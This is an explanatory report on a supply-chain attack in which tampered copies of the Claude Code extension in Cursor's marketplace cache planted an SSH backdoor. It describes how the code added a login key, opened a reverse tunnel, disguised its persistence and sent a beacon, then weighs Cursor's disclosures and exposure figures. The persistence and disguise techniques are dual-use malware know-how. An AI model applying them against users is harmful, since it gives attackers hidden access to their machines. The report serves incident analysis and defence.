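The attacker bypassed the publishing account, so even the strictest protection of that account would not have helped. anoni.net noted that by November 2 neither Cursor nor Anthropic had explained how a malicious package had appeared under Anthropic's name. It inferred that the publishing account had been the only checkpoint between users and a malicious version. That was reasonable given the public information, but it overestimated the marketplace's security.

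On November 13, Cursor described how the attacker had replaced the copies in its cache and wrote that Open VSX "never had the malware". Nobody outside the investigation has published the cache's access logs, so the account rests mainly on Cursor's word. One good reason to believe it is that Cursor was admitting a failure in its own system, when blaming Open VSX or Anthropic would have been more comfortable. The account also fits Microsoft's finding, which would be hard to explain if the attacker had controlled Anthropic's releases.

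The October 29 attack did not reach people through Open VSX in other editors, such as Windsurf. Someone who uses both Windsurf and Cursor on the same computer could still have a malicious copy in Cursor, because each editor normally keeps its own extensions and updates them separately.

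## What the malicious code did on a computer

The 66 lines at the top of extension.js first collected details of the computer. They then added the attacker's login key, tried to switch on the SSH service, opened a reverse tunnel and set it to restart automatically. Finally, they sent the attacker's server a message, called a beacon, with details of the computer and the state of the backdoor.

### How the code started

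The editor runs extension.js using Node.js, software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The attacker put the inserted lines in a function that runs as soon as it is defined, so they ran when Node.js loaded the file. Hall found that they started before the editor called "activate", the function in which an extension normally does its setup.

Cursor loaded the file soon after the editor started, or when the user opened Claude Code's panel, so the user didn't have to type a message to Claude for the code to run. A developer who had installed the extension months earlier and no longer used it could still have run the attacker's code by opening Cursor.

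Malicious JavaScript packages often use install scripts, which are commands that run during installation. Some developers block these scripts as a precaution, but OpenSourceMalware found none in this package, so blocking them would have made no difference.

The code used six standard Node.js modules. They let it start other programs, handle files and file paths, look up facts about the computer, send web requests and compute hashes.

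### The details it collected

The code began with a short survey of the computer. The examples in this table are invented.

| Detail | Example | Possible use to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's name | ana-macbook | Recognising the owner or the company |
| Username | ana | Logging in over SSH, which requires an account name |
| Operating system and processor type | macOS, arm64 | Choosing commands that will work |
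| Home folder | /Users/ana | Finding the user's files |
| Current working folder | /Users/ana/payments | Guessing what the user works on |
| Git email address | ana@bank.example | Identifying the person and often the employer |
| Names of up to 40 environment variables | GITHUB_TOKEN | Learning which services the user has keys for |

The malicious code read the user's email address from the settings of Git, the tool most developers use to track changes to their code. Git attaches that address to each change.

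The last row covers environment variables, where developers often keep secrets. The code took only the variables' names, not their values, and only names containing KEY, TOKEN, SECRET, PASS, AWS or GCP (the last two stand for Amazon's and Google's cloud services). Cursor also lists "environment variable names" among the collected data but doesn't mention the filter or the limit of 40.

Suppose Ana's computer has these four variables:

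```
AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=w7Qe...
ANTHROPIC_API_KEY=k3Vn...
DB_LOGIN=ana:plum-ladder-8
EDITOR_THEME=dark
```

The attacker would have received the first two names but none of the values. The filter would have missed DB_LOGIN, although its value includes a password, because the name contains none of the six strings.

A name can still be useful to a thief. The security researcher Paul McCarty told The Hacker News that the names can show which cloud providers, types of credential and continuous integration (CI) systems a developer uses. CI systems build and test code automatically, and they often hold powerful keys. The attacker would learn from Ana's two names that she probably has an Amazon cloud account and a paid account for Anthropic's models. If the attacker wanted to resell access to AI models, the second name would be a reason to examine her computer further.

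It is not clear why the attacker left the values behind, since the same code could have read them just as easily. The attacker may have expected to collect them later over SSH, and may also have worried that security software would notice recognisable keys leaving the computer.

The survey did not include source code, the contents of project files, saved passwords or conversations with Claude.

### The login key

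The code next created the hidden folder for authorized_keys, the user's list of trusted SSH keys, if the folder did not exist. It then added the attacker's public key to the list.

The attacker labelled the key svc-telemetry. "Svc" is a common abbreviation for "service", and telemetry is data that software automatically reports about its own use. A developer who saw the line might have assumed that the company's IT department had added it.

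The malicious code ran each time the editor loaded the extension, and the label also kept it from adding the same key again. Before adding the key, the code searched the file for svc-telemetry, and if it found the label, it recorded the key as already present. Hall points out that it looked for the label and not for the key itself. He recommends that anyone searching a computer for this attack also check the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key, because an attacker can change a label without affecting the login.

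The code then restricted the permissions on the file and folder so that only the user could read or change them. An SSH service normally ignores a list of trusted keys that other users of the computer can alter, so looser permissions might have led it to reject the attacker's new key.

None of this required administrator rights.

### The attempt to switch on SSH

The next step did require such rights on most computers, and the code went about it differently on each system:

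- On macOS, it checked Remote Login, Apple's name for the SSH service, and was meant to switch it on if it was off.
- On Linux, it tried to start the service with the usual system command, then with two older methods in case the first failed.
- On Windows, it tried to install Microsoft's OpenSSH Server, set it to start automatically and start it.

The macOS command for turning on Remote Login included an option that prevents the system from asking for a password. If the command needed one, it would fail silently. Some users might have entered their password if prompted, but a prompt would have alerted many others that something was wrong.

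Hall found no exploit in the code that could have given it administrator rights. He also found mistakes in the macOS and Windows instructions. This step failed on most computers, but the code still carried on with the tunnel.

### The tunnel

To open the tunnel, the computer had to log in to the attacker's server at 134.209.82.225. It used an account called "tunnel" and a private key that the attacker had included in the extension. The code decoded this key into a temporary file whose name began with .stk_ and ended in ten characters derived from the computer's name and home folder.

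The attack therefore used two pairs of keys, which are easy to confuse:

| | Login key | Tunnel key |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lets the attacker log in to the user's computer | Lets the user's computer log in to the attacker's server |
| Public key | In the user's authorized_keys file | On the attacker's server |
| Private key | With the attacker | Inside the extension |

The attacker had a good reason to use separate keys for the tunnel and for logging in to users' computers. Anyone who unpacked the extension could copy the tunnel's private key, and security researchers did. If that key had also worked for logging in, a researcher or another criminal could have accessed the computers.

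The command that opened the tunnel was nearly the same as the one Ana used to reach her laptop from the office. She chose port 2222 on her server, which works for one laptop. The attacker expected many computers to connect to the same server, and they could not all use one port. The malicious command therefore set the port to 0, which makes the server assign each computer a free port.

It also requested that the server accept connections to that port from anywhere on the internet. OpenSourceMalware notes that whether the server did so depended on its settings, which are not public. Either way, the attacker could use the tunnel from the server itself. If the server did accept outside connections, strangers could also have reached the user's SSH service, but they would have needed a key or password to log in.

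Several other options kept the connection quiet and stable. An SSH client normally asks the user to confirm a server it has not seen before, then remembers that server. The malicious code turned off this prompt and discarded the record. It also told the client to use only the tunnel key, so that it would not offer the user's own keys to the attacker's server.

The client checked the connection every 30 seconds and closed it after three unanswered checks. The code then waited about a minute and tried again. If Ana's Wi-Fi failed briefly, the tunnel could be back roughly two and a half minutes after the connection dropped. On macOS and Linux, the code used autossh, a program that restarts broken SSH connections, if the user had it installed.

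### How the tunnel survived a restart

A tunnel opened this way would close when the computer shut down, so the code wrote a small script outside the extension's folder and set the operating system to run it. The script contained the tunnel key and everything else it needed to reconnect, so it could run without Cursor or the extension. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the script.

| System | Files in the user's .config folder | What started the script |
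|---|---|---|
| macOS | .smt and .smtk | A LaunchAgent called com.apple.sysmond |
| Windows | smt.cmd and smtk | A scheduled task called SysMon, or sysmon.cmd in the Startup folder |
| Linux | .smt and .smtk | An entry in the user's crontab |

A LaunchAgent is a file that makes macOS start a program when a user logs in. This one also made macOS restart the script whenever it stopped. The code loaded the LaunchAgent immediately, so the script could run before the next login.

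The name com.apple.sysmond disguised the file as part of macOS. Apple's background programs have names that start with com.apple, and macOS has a genuine process called sysmond, so a user who saw the name in a list would have had little reason to question it. The file's location was a better clue, because Apple keeps its LaunchAgents in a protected system folder and this file was in the user's Library folder.

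On Windows, the code first tried to create a scheduled task that would run under the SYSTEM account whenever the computer started. SYSTEM is a built-in account with more power than an ordinary administrator, and creating such a task requires administrator rights. If the code could not confirm that the task existed, it copied a script to the user's Startup folder, and Windows would run the script when that user logged in. The code probably used the Startup folder in most cases, since few people run their editor as an administrator.

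On Windows, the attacker named the scheduled task SysMon, after Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that records what programs do on a computer. Many companies install Sysmon to help detect attacks. An administrator could easily have overlooked the task on a computer that was supposed to have Sysmon, although the real tool runs as a Windows service, not a scheduled task. Focused Hunts' *Tampered Claude Code Extension in the Cursor Marketplace Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) recommends the genuine Sysmon's logs as one place to look for traces of the attack.

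On Linux, the code added a line to the user's crontab, a list of commands that the system runs at set times. The line made the system run the script after every restart, even before the user logged in. The line had no disguise like the names used on macOS and Windows, but the script's name began with a dot, which hides a file from ordinary listings on Linux and macOS. Cursor's list of altered packages includes none for Linux, so this part of the code may never have run on a user's computer.

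### The beacon

About a second and a half later, the code looked up the computer's public internet address using two legitimate websites that only show visitors their own address. It then put everything it had collected into one message and sent it to port 8099 on the attacker's server.

The message also reported on the backdoor, according to Cursor. The code that Hall published recorded, for example, whether it had just added the login key or found it already there, and the computer's response to a query about Remote Login. With these reports, the attacker could see which computers were worth trying to log in to and would have had the username needed for each.

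The beacon worked on far more computers than the remote login did, because it didn't need administrator rights or an SSH service. It only had to send a web request, which most home and office networks allow. A company firewall might have blocked the unusual port. Otherwise, anyone who ran the malicious code while the attacker's server was working should assume that the server received their public IP address and the details in the first table.

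The code sent the message over unencrypted HTTP. Anyone able to watch the traffic, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, could have read it. For the same reason, the security team at a company that records its network traffic can open the recorded message and see exactly which variable names were sent.

The code also sent a copy to port 8099 on the user's own computer, where nothing would normally be listening. The attacker may have used that address while testing the code and forgotten to remove it.

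### Why the attacker needed no second program

Unlike the code in many attacks, including the fake Solidity extension in 2025, the malicious Claude Code versions did not download a larger piece of code. OpenSourceMalware found that the code ignored the server's reply to the beacon, so the attacker could not use that reply to send new instructions or files.

Most of the software the code needed was already on the computer, so it did not need a download. macOS, current versions of Windows and most Linux systems come with an SSH client, which can open a reverse tunnel. The extension supplied the two keys and the text of the scripts. The only large component missing from a typical Windows computer was the SSH server, so the code instructed Windows to install Microsoft's version.

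This made the attack harder to notice in some ways. Antivirus programs look for known malicious programs, but this attack connected through the ordinary SSH client that developers use every day. Companies also had no download site to block. But researchers could read the whole automatic attack in 66 lines, and several published descriptions within a day.

The code did not show what the attacker planned to do after logging in. The Hacker News reported that nobody had seen further malware. However, an attacker with a working login can run commands and copy files to or from the computer, and could have installed other programs by hand.

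Such a login would also have exposed the values that the beacon left out. Developers often set environment variables in a text file in their home folder. An attacker logged in as Ana could open that file and find her Amazon and Anthropic keys, as well as the database password that the filter missed. Cursor therefore warned that the limited collection "does not rule out later credential access over the backdoor", and advised people with affected computers to replace every credential accessible from them.

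### Where the published analyses differ

OpenSourceMalware and Phorion agree on nearly everything the code was written to do. They differ mainly on the attempt to switch on SSH. OpenSourceMalware read the code, described the instructions for each system, and warned that they might fail without sufficient rights. Hall, who concentrated on macOS, also examined how Apple's command responds to an ordinary user, and found one of the mistakes that way. OpenSourceMalware gives the more complete description of what the attacker intended on all three systems, but Hall's is the better guide to what happened on a Mac.

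Both analyses looked at version 2.1.313, but their findings should apply equally to 2.1.312, which Cursor lists with the same malicious code.

Sophos X-Ops, the research team at the security company Sophos, also wrote about the attack. According to CodeReport Global's *Claude Code 2.1.313 Backdoor* (2026), the team gave the same exposure period as Cursor's notice, converted to UTC, so it may have taken the period from that notice.

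## Whether the attacker could log in

The attacker could not log in to most computers because the tunnel led to an SSH service that was off. The main exceptions were computers whose owners had already turned the service on. Nobody has publicly documented a login through the backdoor.

### What a login required

For the attacker to log in to Ana's laptop through the backdoor, four things had to be true at the same time:

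- Ana's list of trusted keys contained the attacker's public key.
- The laptop's SSH service was running and accepted that key.
- The laptop had an open tunnel to the attacker's server.
- The attacker's server was working.

The malicious code could add the key and open the tunnel with Ana's ordinary user permissions, although a company firewall might have blocked the connection. The server worked until its hosting provider took it offline. Cursor had already reported the shutdown in its notice before revising the notice at 11:30 a.m. on October 30, so the tunnels stopped working within about 33 hours after the first malicious version appeared.

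The attacker did not need the tunnel to reach some computers. For example, companies rent Macs in data centres to build iPhone apps, and their developers often connect to these Macs over SSH. If such a Mac ran the malicious code and accepts SSH connections from the internet, the attacker could connect to it directly, using the public address and username in the beacon. Taking the attacker's server offline did not prevent this, because the key stays in the list until somebody removes it.

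A computer that is still infected also tries to reach the old server about once a minute, and the code turned off the check of the server's identity. If the attacker rented the same address again, the tunnels could reopen.

### The mistake on macOS

The code used an Apple command to check whether Remote Login was on. It would try to turn the service on only if the command's output contained the word "Off".

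Hall found that when an ordinary user runs the command, it prints a message beginning "You need administrator access to run this tool" instead of reporting whether SSH is on. The message doesn't contain "Off", so the code treated SSH as already running, skipped the attempt to turn it on, and went on to the tunnel.

Apple's command also returns 0 when it refuses, which programs normally take to mean success. A proper error number would not have helped the attacker, though, because the code that Hall published turns a failed command into an empty answer, which doesn't contain "Off" either. The attacker should have made the code try to switch SSH on unless the answer was clearly "On". The mistake would have been easy to miss on a test Mac with Remote Login already on, because the backdoor would have worked there.

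Even with a correct check, the command to turn on Remote Login would have failed on most Macs. It could not ask for a password, so it could succeed only where the Mac needed none at that moment. Some developers set up their Macs that way for convenience, and the faulty check may have protected them. Recent versions of macOS also require a program to have Full Disk Access, a permission that users grant in the system settings, before it can turn Remote Login on or off.

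The mistake also made the beacon less useful to the attacker, because on most Macs its entry for Remote Login contained only the message about administrator access. The attacker would have had to try each tunnel to learn which Macs were open. Both altered versions contained the same malicious code, so there is no sign that the attacker noticed the problem and corrected it.

Cursor lists the command that turns on Remote Login among the signs of the attack, but Hall notes that this command never ran on Macs where the extension had ordinary rights. A company that searched its records only for that command could miss most of its affected Macs.

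### The mistake on Windows

On Windows, the code was meant to install and start Microsoft's SSH server through PowerShell, a tool for running administrative commands. But the helper function it used starts every command through `/bin/sh`, the standard shell (a program that reads and runs commands) on macOS and Linux. A standard Windows computer has no `/bin/sh`, so PowerShell would never have received the instructions.

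The macOS code uses the same helper. The attacker probably wrote it for macOS and Linux, then reused it on Windows without testing it there. Many Windows developers have this shell because it comes with Git for Windows, but Git keeps it in its own folder, where the helper would not have found it.

Hall was more tentative about Windows, writing that the code "looks like" it has this bug. The conclusion for an ordinary Windows user doesn't depend on the bug, because installing the SSH server requires administrator rights.

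### Which computers were open

This table assumes that the malicious code ran while the attacker's server was working, and that nobody changed the SSH settings afterwards.

| Computer | SSH service after the code ran | Could the attacker log in? |
|---|---|---|
| Mac with Remote Login off, ordinary rights | Off | No |
| Mac with Remote Login already on | On | Yes, with usual settings |
| Mac with Remote Login off, Cursor started with administrator rights | Possibly on | Possibly |
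| Windows PC without an SSH server, ordinary rights | Not installed | No |
| Windows PC without an SSH server, Cursor started with administrator rights | Probably not installed | Probably not |
| Windows PC with an SSH server already running | On | Depends on the type of account |

On a standard Mac with Remote Login off, the tunnel could work, but the attacker could not log in, even with the right key, because no SSH service would be available to accept it.

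Whether the attacker could log in might change while the tunnel was open. Suppose Ana's Mac ran the malicious code on the morning of October 29, and that afternoon she turned on Remote Login to copy files from another Mac. The attacker could have logged in from that moment, without any further action by the malicious code.

If Remote Login was already on, the mistake in the code made no difference, because the code did not need to switch it on. The attacker's key would then have worked unless the owner had limited Remote Login to selected users in Apple's settings or a company had required a second proof of identity.

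On a Windows PC running an SSH server, whether the attacker could log in depended on the type of account. By default, Microsoft's server ignores an administrator's personal list of trusted keys and reads a shared list in a protected folder instead. Only the personal list appears among the changed files in Cursor's notice, so the attacker's key probably would not have worked for an administrator's account, which is what most people use on a home PC. It would have worked for an employee without administrator rights. Cursor's check for Windows looks in both lists.

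Some people run their editor with administrator rights. On a Mac, this would have let the code correctly check whether Remote Login was on and change the setting, although Full Disk Access could still have been an obstacle. On Windows, the faulty helper would still have stopped the installation of the SSH server. The code could have created its scheduled task under the SYSTEM account, but the tunnel would have led to a computer with no SSH server.

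Cursor lists no altered Linux build. Such a build could have been much worse for users, because a remote Linux server that a developer works on through Cursor usually has an SSH service running already, so the attacker would not have needed to turn it on.

### Cursor's assessment

In its notice, Cursor attributes the failure to errors in the malicious code and says that "this step would fail" except in "highly unusual circumstances" in which someone had started Cursor with administrator rights. The sentence appears in an item about adding the key, enabling SSH and opening the tunnel, so a reader could easily think that all three failed. But Cursor says later in the notice that the extension still added the key and installed persistence, so the statement makes sense only for the attempt to enable SSH.

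Hall's findings support Cursor on that attempt. The exception for administrator rights makes sense on a Mac but is probably more cautious than necessary on Windows.

But Cursor also wrote that, on computers where the attempt failed, the attacker "could not have logged in through the tunnel". This is true only if SSH was already off. Hall had warned on October 30 that a Mac with Remote Login on, or one whose owner turned it on later, was open to the attacker. The revised notice, published the same day, repeats Cursor's claim without mentioning such computers. Cursor's November 13 account does not discuss whether the backdoor worked.

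Phorion's conclusion was more cautious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026), the technology news site BleepingComputer reported Phorion as saying that the errors likely prevented remote access on many Windows and macOS systems. That wording allows for exceptions. OpenSourceMalware described the impact as persistent remote access. The attacker intended this, but the description overstates what the code achieved on an ordinary laptop.

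The importance of the gap in Cursor's statement depends on how many developers had SSH running, and neither Cursor nor Phorion gives a figure. Developers have more reasons than most people to turn on Remote Login. They may use it to work on an office Mac from home, copy files between computers, or let an automated system build software on a spare Mac. Some then forget to turn it off. The share of developers with it on is probably small, but if, for example, 2,000 Macs had run the code and 2% of them had Remote Login on, 40 would have been open.

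### Received, installed, logged in

In its first notice, Cursor said that at most 5,000 users "were affected". In its November account, it said that they "potentially received" the malicious build. The later wording is better, because a user could receive the package without the attacker having access to their computer.

A user **received the package** when their editor downloaded and unpacked a malicious copy. The copy did nothing until the editor loaded it. If the editor downloaded 2.1.313 but replaced it with the genuine 2.1.314 before loading it, the attacker's code never ran.

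**The code installed parts of the backdoor.** It added the key, set up the tunnel to restart and sent the beacon. The code carried on after errors, so some of these actions could fail while others succeeded. For example, security software might have blocked the new startup script but not the beacon. Cursor's check looks for the attacker's key, so it can detect this but not whether anyone used the key.

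**The attacker logged in.** This was by far the most serious outcome, because the user could have lost almost anything in their account. A user whose computer sent a beacon but had SSH off lost only the details in the beacon.

Neither Cursor's two statements nor the analyses by Phorion and OpenSourceMalware report such a login, but this is fairly weak evidence that none took place. The analysts studied the code, which can't show what the attacker did later. Cursor investigated its own systems and would normally have no access to the SSH records on its users' computers.

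Those records would be the best place to look. An SSH service normally logs the key's fingerprint with each successful login, so a login with the attacker's key would be recognisable. It would appear to come from the computer's own address, 127.0.0.1, because the tunnel's SSH client runs on the same computer and makes the final connection. Someone who searched the log only for unfamiliar addresses would miss it, and the record may not last long because macOS deletes older log entries. The attacker's server might also have recorded the tunnels and any attempts to use them. Cursor has not said whether anyone copied the server's data before the provider took it offline.

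## How many people were affected

Cursor said that at most 5,000 users may have received the malicious extension, that fewer than 0.05% of users had coding agent traces exposed, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. It gave no figure for the people whose support emails or contact details the attacker accessed, so outsiders can't calculate a total.

### What each figure counts

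In November, Cursor described the 5,000 as users who "requested specific cached versions of the extension" on October 29. The editor probably sent most of these requests automatically. It made no difference whether these users had Privacy Mode on or had ever used Cursor's own agents.

The 0.05% are people whose old sessions were in the storage bucket that Cursor shared with Fireworks, whether or not they had the Claude Code extension. Someone who tried Cursor for a month in 2025 and then went back to VS Code could be in this group, although the malicious extension could never have reached them.

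Cursor's 0.05% figure could be a share of all users or only of those with Privacy Mode off, which would be fewer people. The sentence containing it begins "For users not using Privacy Mode" and then gives the figure as a percentage "of users".

The third figure is a share of customers, but Cursor doesn't define "customer", so a company with 300 developers might count as one. The figure appears in Cursor's description of the traces, before any mention of the support team, so it probably leaves out the credentials that users sent to support.

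Cursor's count may also leave out customers who lost only a password like the one for Tom's database. The payment key in his trace is clearly an API credential, but many people would not call the password one.

### An example with a million users

In its account of the incident, Cursor doesn't give its total number of users, so suppose it has one million, of whom 600,000 have their own accounts and 400,000 work for 20,000 companies that pay for them. If each company counts as one customer, Cursor would have 620,000 customers.

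| Group | Cursor's figure | Number in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Users who may have received the malicious extension | At most 5,000 | At most 5,000 |
| Users with exposed traces | Fewer than 0.05% of users | Fewer than 500 |
| Customers with exposed API credentials | Less than 0.01% of customers | Fewer than 62 |

If the 0.05% refers only to users with Privacy Mode off, and 400,000 of the million have it off, the second number falls to 200.

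With five million users and the same mix of customers, the limits for traces and credentials would rise to 2,500 and 310, but the first limit would still be 5,000. Percentages also make a group sound small. 5,000 people with a possible backdoor would be 0.5% of the million users in the example.

The three numbers can't be added together because one person can be in more than one group. For example, a developer who used Cursor's agent in 2025 with Privacy Mode off and whose editor updated the Claude Code extension on October 29 could be in all three.

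The number of customers with exposed credentials is also a poor measure of the damage. The 62 might include both a student with an expired key and a bank whose key gave access to a database of account holders. Those account holders would not be included in any of Cursor's figures.

### How the wording of the 5,000 figure changed

The first version of Cursor's notice said "At most 5,000 users were affected" and promised to contact them directly.

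The sentence is missing from the Japanese edition of the revised notice, in which Cursor named both versions. It seems to have been removed from the English notice too, since Bot Mutiny wrote on November 1 that the notice gave no number of affected users. Bot Mutiny credited the figure to BleepingComputer, which had reported that up to 5,000 developers "were exposed", but the figure came from Cursor. Ars Technica had attributed it to the company, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*.

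Someone who read only the revised notice could therefore have taken the number for a journalist's estimate. Cursor has not said why it removed the sentence. It may have wanted to recount after finding the second altered version, or thought "affected" was too strong.

On November 13, Cursor gave the same figure as before, writing that at most 5,000 users "potentially received the malicious build", although its account now covered two versions instead of one. Either the first count already included requests for 2.1.312, or Cursor had rounded up enough to cover them.

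Some press reports kept the more careful wording. Lazzaroni (2026) wrote in *Cursor victime d’une cyberattaque* that up to 5,000 users had potentially received the extension, but the article's full headline said that hackers were getting into users' computers, which nobody had shown.

### Why 5,000 is an upper limit

Cursor counted requests made on October 29, but the malicious copies were available for only about eleven hours that day. If Cursor counted the whole day, the figure includes people who downloaded Anthropic's genuine 2.1.313 outside those hours. It may also include people who requested a build that the attacker had not altered, such as the one for Linux, since Cursor refers to "specific cached versions" and doesn't mention builds. Some of the requests counted may also have been downloads that failed partway.

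These possibilities all mean that fewer people received a malicious copy than Cursor counted. There must be even fewer working backdoors, because most computers that ran the code had no SSH service for the attacker to log in to.

The figure is a less certain upper limit on the number of computers affected. A developer with a desktop and a laptop is one user but could have received two malicious copies. Some companies download an extension once and then distribute it to their staff, so Cursor might have recorded one request for a file that fifty computers received. Cursor has not said how it matched requests to users or whether it allowed for such cases.

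### The other data

Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reported that the intrusion had reached several internal systems and customer data. Cursor describes some of this data as "limited" or "select" but gives no numbers. The risk depends on the kind of data:

| Data | Whom it concerned | How a thief could use it |
|---|---|---|
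| Archived source code | Cursor, and the business contacts whose details were in some of it | Searching for keys and learning how Cursor builds its software |
| Support data and emails | People who had asked Cursor for help | Learning about their systems and using any credentials they had sent |
| Contact details | People whose details Cursor kept in its software services | Sending them convincing fake emails |
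| Product usage figures | Probably individual users, companies or both | Finding the customers who use Cursor most |
| Summaries of agent conversations | Some users of Cursor's agents | Learning what they were working on |

A list of Cursor users' contact details is more useful to a criminal than a list of random addresses, even though such details are often public already. From October 30, Cursor was sending customers real messages about the attack, and its notice asked some of them to download and run a script. A criminal with the list could have sent a similar message with a malicious script. Cursor has not reported any such messages.

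The summaries probably contained fewer secrets than the traces. A summary of Tom's session might record that the agent had corrected the database address in his shop's settings, without including the password. But a summary could still reveal an unannounced product or a security flaw that someone had asked the agent to fix.

Cursor doesn't say whether any of the summaries came from people who use Privacy Mode. It says these people's "prompts and code" were not affected. Strictly speaking, a summary is neither, but Cursor may have meant to include summaries.

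Cursor's assurance to people who were not notified covers only the traces. Cursor says it directly notified customers whose support or business data "may have been involved", so a company may have received a notice that its employees never saw.

### What Cursor says was not affected

Besides the prompts and code of people who use Privacy Mode, Cursor lists the following as unaffected:

- data that customers are sending to Cursor now, including active requests to AI models
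- the production systems and infrastructure that run Cursor
- the Cursor app, its official updates and the code that Cursor ships
- other products, including Cloud Agents for customer teams, Grok Bot and the rest of SpaceX's AI products
- every other extension in Cursor's extension marketplace
- plugins from the separate Cursor Marketplace
- customers' code repositories.

Most of these statements are easy to reconcile with the attack. The two about production systems and customers' repositories need a closer look.

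### Production systems

Programmers usually call a system "production" if real users depend on it, rather than only developers who are building or testing software. The marketplace cache was a production system by that definition, because users' editors downloaded extensions from it every day, and the attacker changed what they received.

Cursor must be using the phrase "production systems and infrastructure that run Cursor" in a narrower sense, probably to mean the servers that handle accounts, process requests to AI models and run agents. Someone who can replace a file in the cache can't necessarily run a program on those servers or read the code that passes through them.

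This is a reasonable distinction for an engineer to make, and it is useful to customers, because an attacker inside the servers that process requests could have read the code of people who had never installed Claude Code. But customers could easily misread the statement as saying that the attacker changed nothing users relied on. For someone who received the malicious extension, it made little difference which of Cursor's systems had delivered it, since the code ran on their own computer.

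Cursor discloses the change to the cache in the same account. It also writes that the incident involved "systems we operated", without separating production systems from others. The list would have been clearer if it had named the extension cache as an exception.

### Customers' code repositories

Cursor says that the attacker did not affect its customers' code repositories, which hold a project's files and the history of changes to them. Many companies keep their repositories on a service such as GitHub, and developers work on copies on their own computers. The attacker could still have obtained some of the code in the repositories, because a trace can contain any file that the agent read.

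Suppose the repository for Tom's shop has 400 files. Tom asks the agent to fix a fault in the checkout page, and the agent reads six files and changes one. The trace then contains whatever the agent read of those six files, along with the change. A thief who copies the trace gets this code without connecting to the repository. The trace doesn't contain the other 394 files or the project's history.

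Even six files can reveal a lot, because the agent chose them for their relevance to the task. If Tom had asked it to find out why customers could see each other's orders, the trace would contain the faulty code and probably an explanation of what was wrong. If he never fixed the fault, a trace from 2025 could still help an attacker in late 2026.

Cursor's list supports this reading. Cursor included the prompts and code of people who use Privacy Mode among the things that were not affected, which would be odd if the traces had contained nobody's code.

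If Tom's configuration file had included a GitHub token, the thief could also have used it to download all 400 files in the repository from GitHub. GitHub might have a record of this, but Cursor normally wouldn't. Cursor doesn't explain how it checked customers' repositories, so its statement is stronger evidence about its own systems than about the services where customers keep their code. Anyone whose repository token was exposed should check the access records at the service that issued it.

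### Documented consequences

The attacker used some of the exposed credentials against Cursor, but Cursor doesn't report any being used against the customers they belonged to. Nobody has publicly documented a theft of money or code from a Cursor user through the attack. No lawsuit or regulatory filing over Cursor's losses appears to have been public by early December 2026.

The best-documented harm to individuals from the Fireworks breaches was at Uber. According to David, Uber says that an attacker used its supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier. Uber cut the connection on October 9 and filed notices with state attorneys general on November 10. *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) put the number of people in the state filings so far at nearly 7,900. They are Uber's drivers and the data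 was Uber's, so none of them should be added to Cursor's figures.

American states generally require a company to notify people when somebody steals their name together with certain other details, such as a driver's licence or bank account number. Source code and API keys usually don't count, even though a stolen key can do more damage than a licence number. Cursor may therefore have had nothing to file in most states, unless the support emails contained details these laws cover. So the difference in public filings doesn't show that the incident at Uber was worse.

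Other reports might not be public. In the European Union, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authorities don't normally publish these reports. In the United States, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors if it is material, that is, important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decisions. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, is so large that an incident could be serious for thousands of developers without being material to its investors.

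## How Cursor detected, disclosed and repaired the breach

Cursor says its monitoring systems detected an intruder. The order of its account suggests that this happened before the malicious extension appeared, but Cursor has not said how long before. It removed the extension after about eleven hours, temporarily closed its whole extension marketplace and eventually replaced every credential in use on its internal systems. The public learned of the extension within a day but did not learn of the wider intrusion until two weeks later.

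### The first response to the intruder

Cursor's November account describes the attack in a numbered list, which has the detection after the theft of the traces and before the malicious release of October 29. All the dated items are in chronological order, so readers will naturally assume the detection came before the release, but Cursor doesn't say so outright.

Once Cursor knew of the intruder, it deactivated the key it had given Fireworks. This stopped further copying, but the attacker could still use the credentials in the traces they had already copied. Cursor began cancelling and replacing credentials. It also looked for other places the attacker had reached and cut off access to each one as it found it.

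Cursor also switched off some internal and product services, which broke certain features for customers. The company says it went "well beyond what the evidence required". An intruder can't use a service that is off, and staff can examine it without anyone changing it at the same time.

These measures did not stop the attacker from using a stolen credential to write to the marketplace cache on October 29. Cursor says it replaced exposed credentials in order of risk, and a credential that can change software on thousands of computers should be among the first replaced. Cursor may not have known that the attacker had this one, may not have realised what it could do, or may have run out of time.

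### The missing date

If Cursor noticed the intruder on the evening of October 28, its staff had a few hours, mostly at night, to work out which credentials the attacker had and cancel the right one. Few companies would have managed that. If Cursor noticed on October 10, its staff had nearly three weeks, and leaving that credential valid would be a serious failure.

Cursor began notifying customers on October 30. After detecting the breach, it needed some time to find out whose keys were in the stolen traces, but until customers were notified, the attacker could use their keys without their knowledge.

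None of the press coverage gives the date Cursor discovered the intruder. Le Monde Informatique describes the detection and the cancelled key without dating either. David's table of public dates for Fireworks and its customers has an entry for the malicious extension but none for Cursor's discovery of the intruder. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, wrote that Cursor began containment efforts immediately after detecting the tampering. That may be true of the extension, but it doesn't establish when Cursor discovered the earlier intrusion.

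The dates when other customers heard about the theft give only a rough idea of when Cursor noticed the intruder. Uber heard from its supplier on October 9 and cut the connection that day, while Notion heard nothing from Fireworks until the evening of November 2. Cursor says its own monitoring detected the intruder, and it has not said when Fireworks warned it. If Cursor noticed the intruder after October 9, its key was still active after Fireworks had publicly reported a theft of customers' keys. But Fireworks said at the time that the theft affected a limited number of accounts, so a customer that had received no warning might reasonably have thought it was safe.

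Service disruptions are another possible clue to when Cursor responded, since it switched things off after the detection. *Multiple services degraded* (2026), from the outage-tracking site Pingoru, lists several faults at Cursor on October 29, including in Cloud Agents, Auto Review and VS Code extensions. Another fault began at about 11 p.m. Pacific Time on October 30 and affected Cursor's website as well. The timing would fit a response that was well under way by October 29, but Pingoru gives no causes, and online services often have faults for ordinary reasons.

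Notion published a day-by-day list of what Fireworks had told it and what it had done, and corrected the list on November 12 as it learned more. Cursor could at least have published the day it discovered the breach. The attacker knew by November 13 that Cursor had found them, so they would have learned little from the date.

### Who noticed the malicious extension

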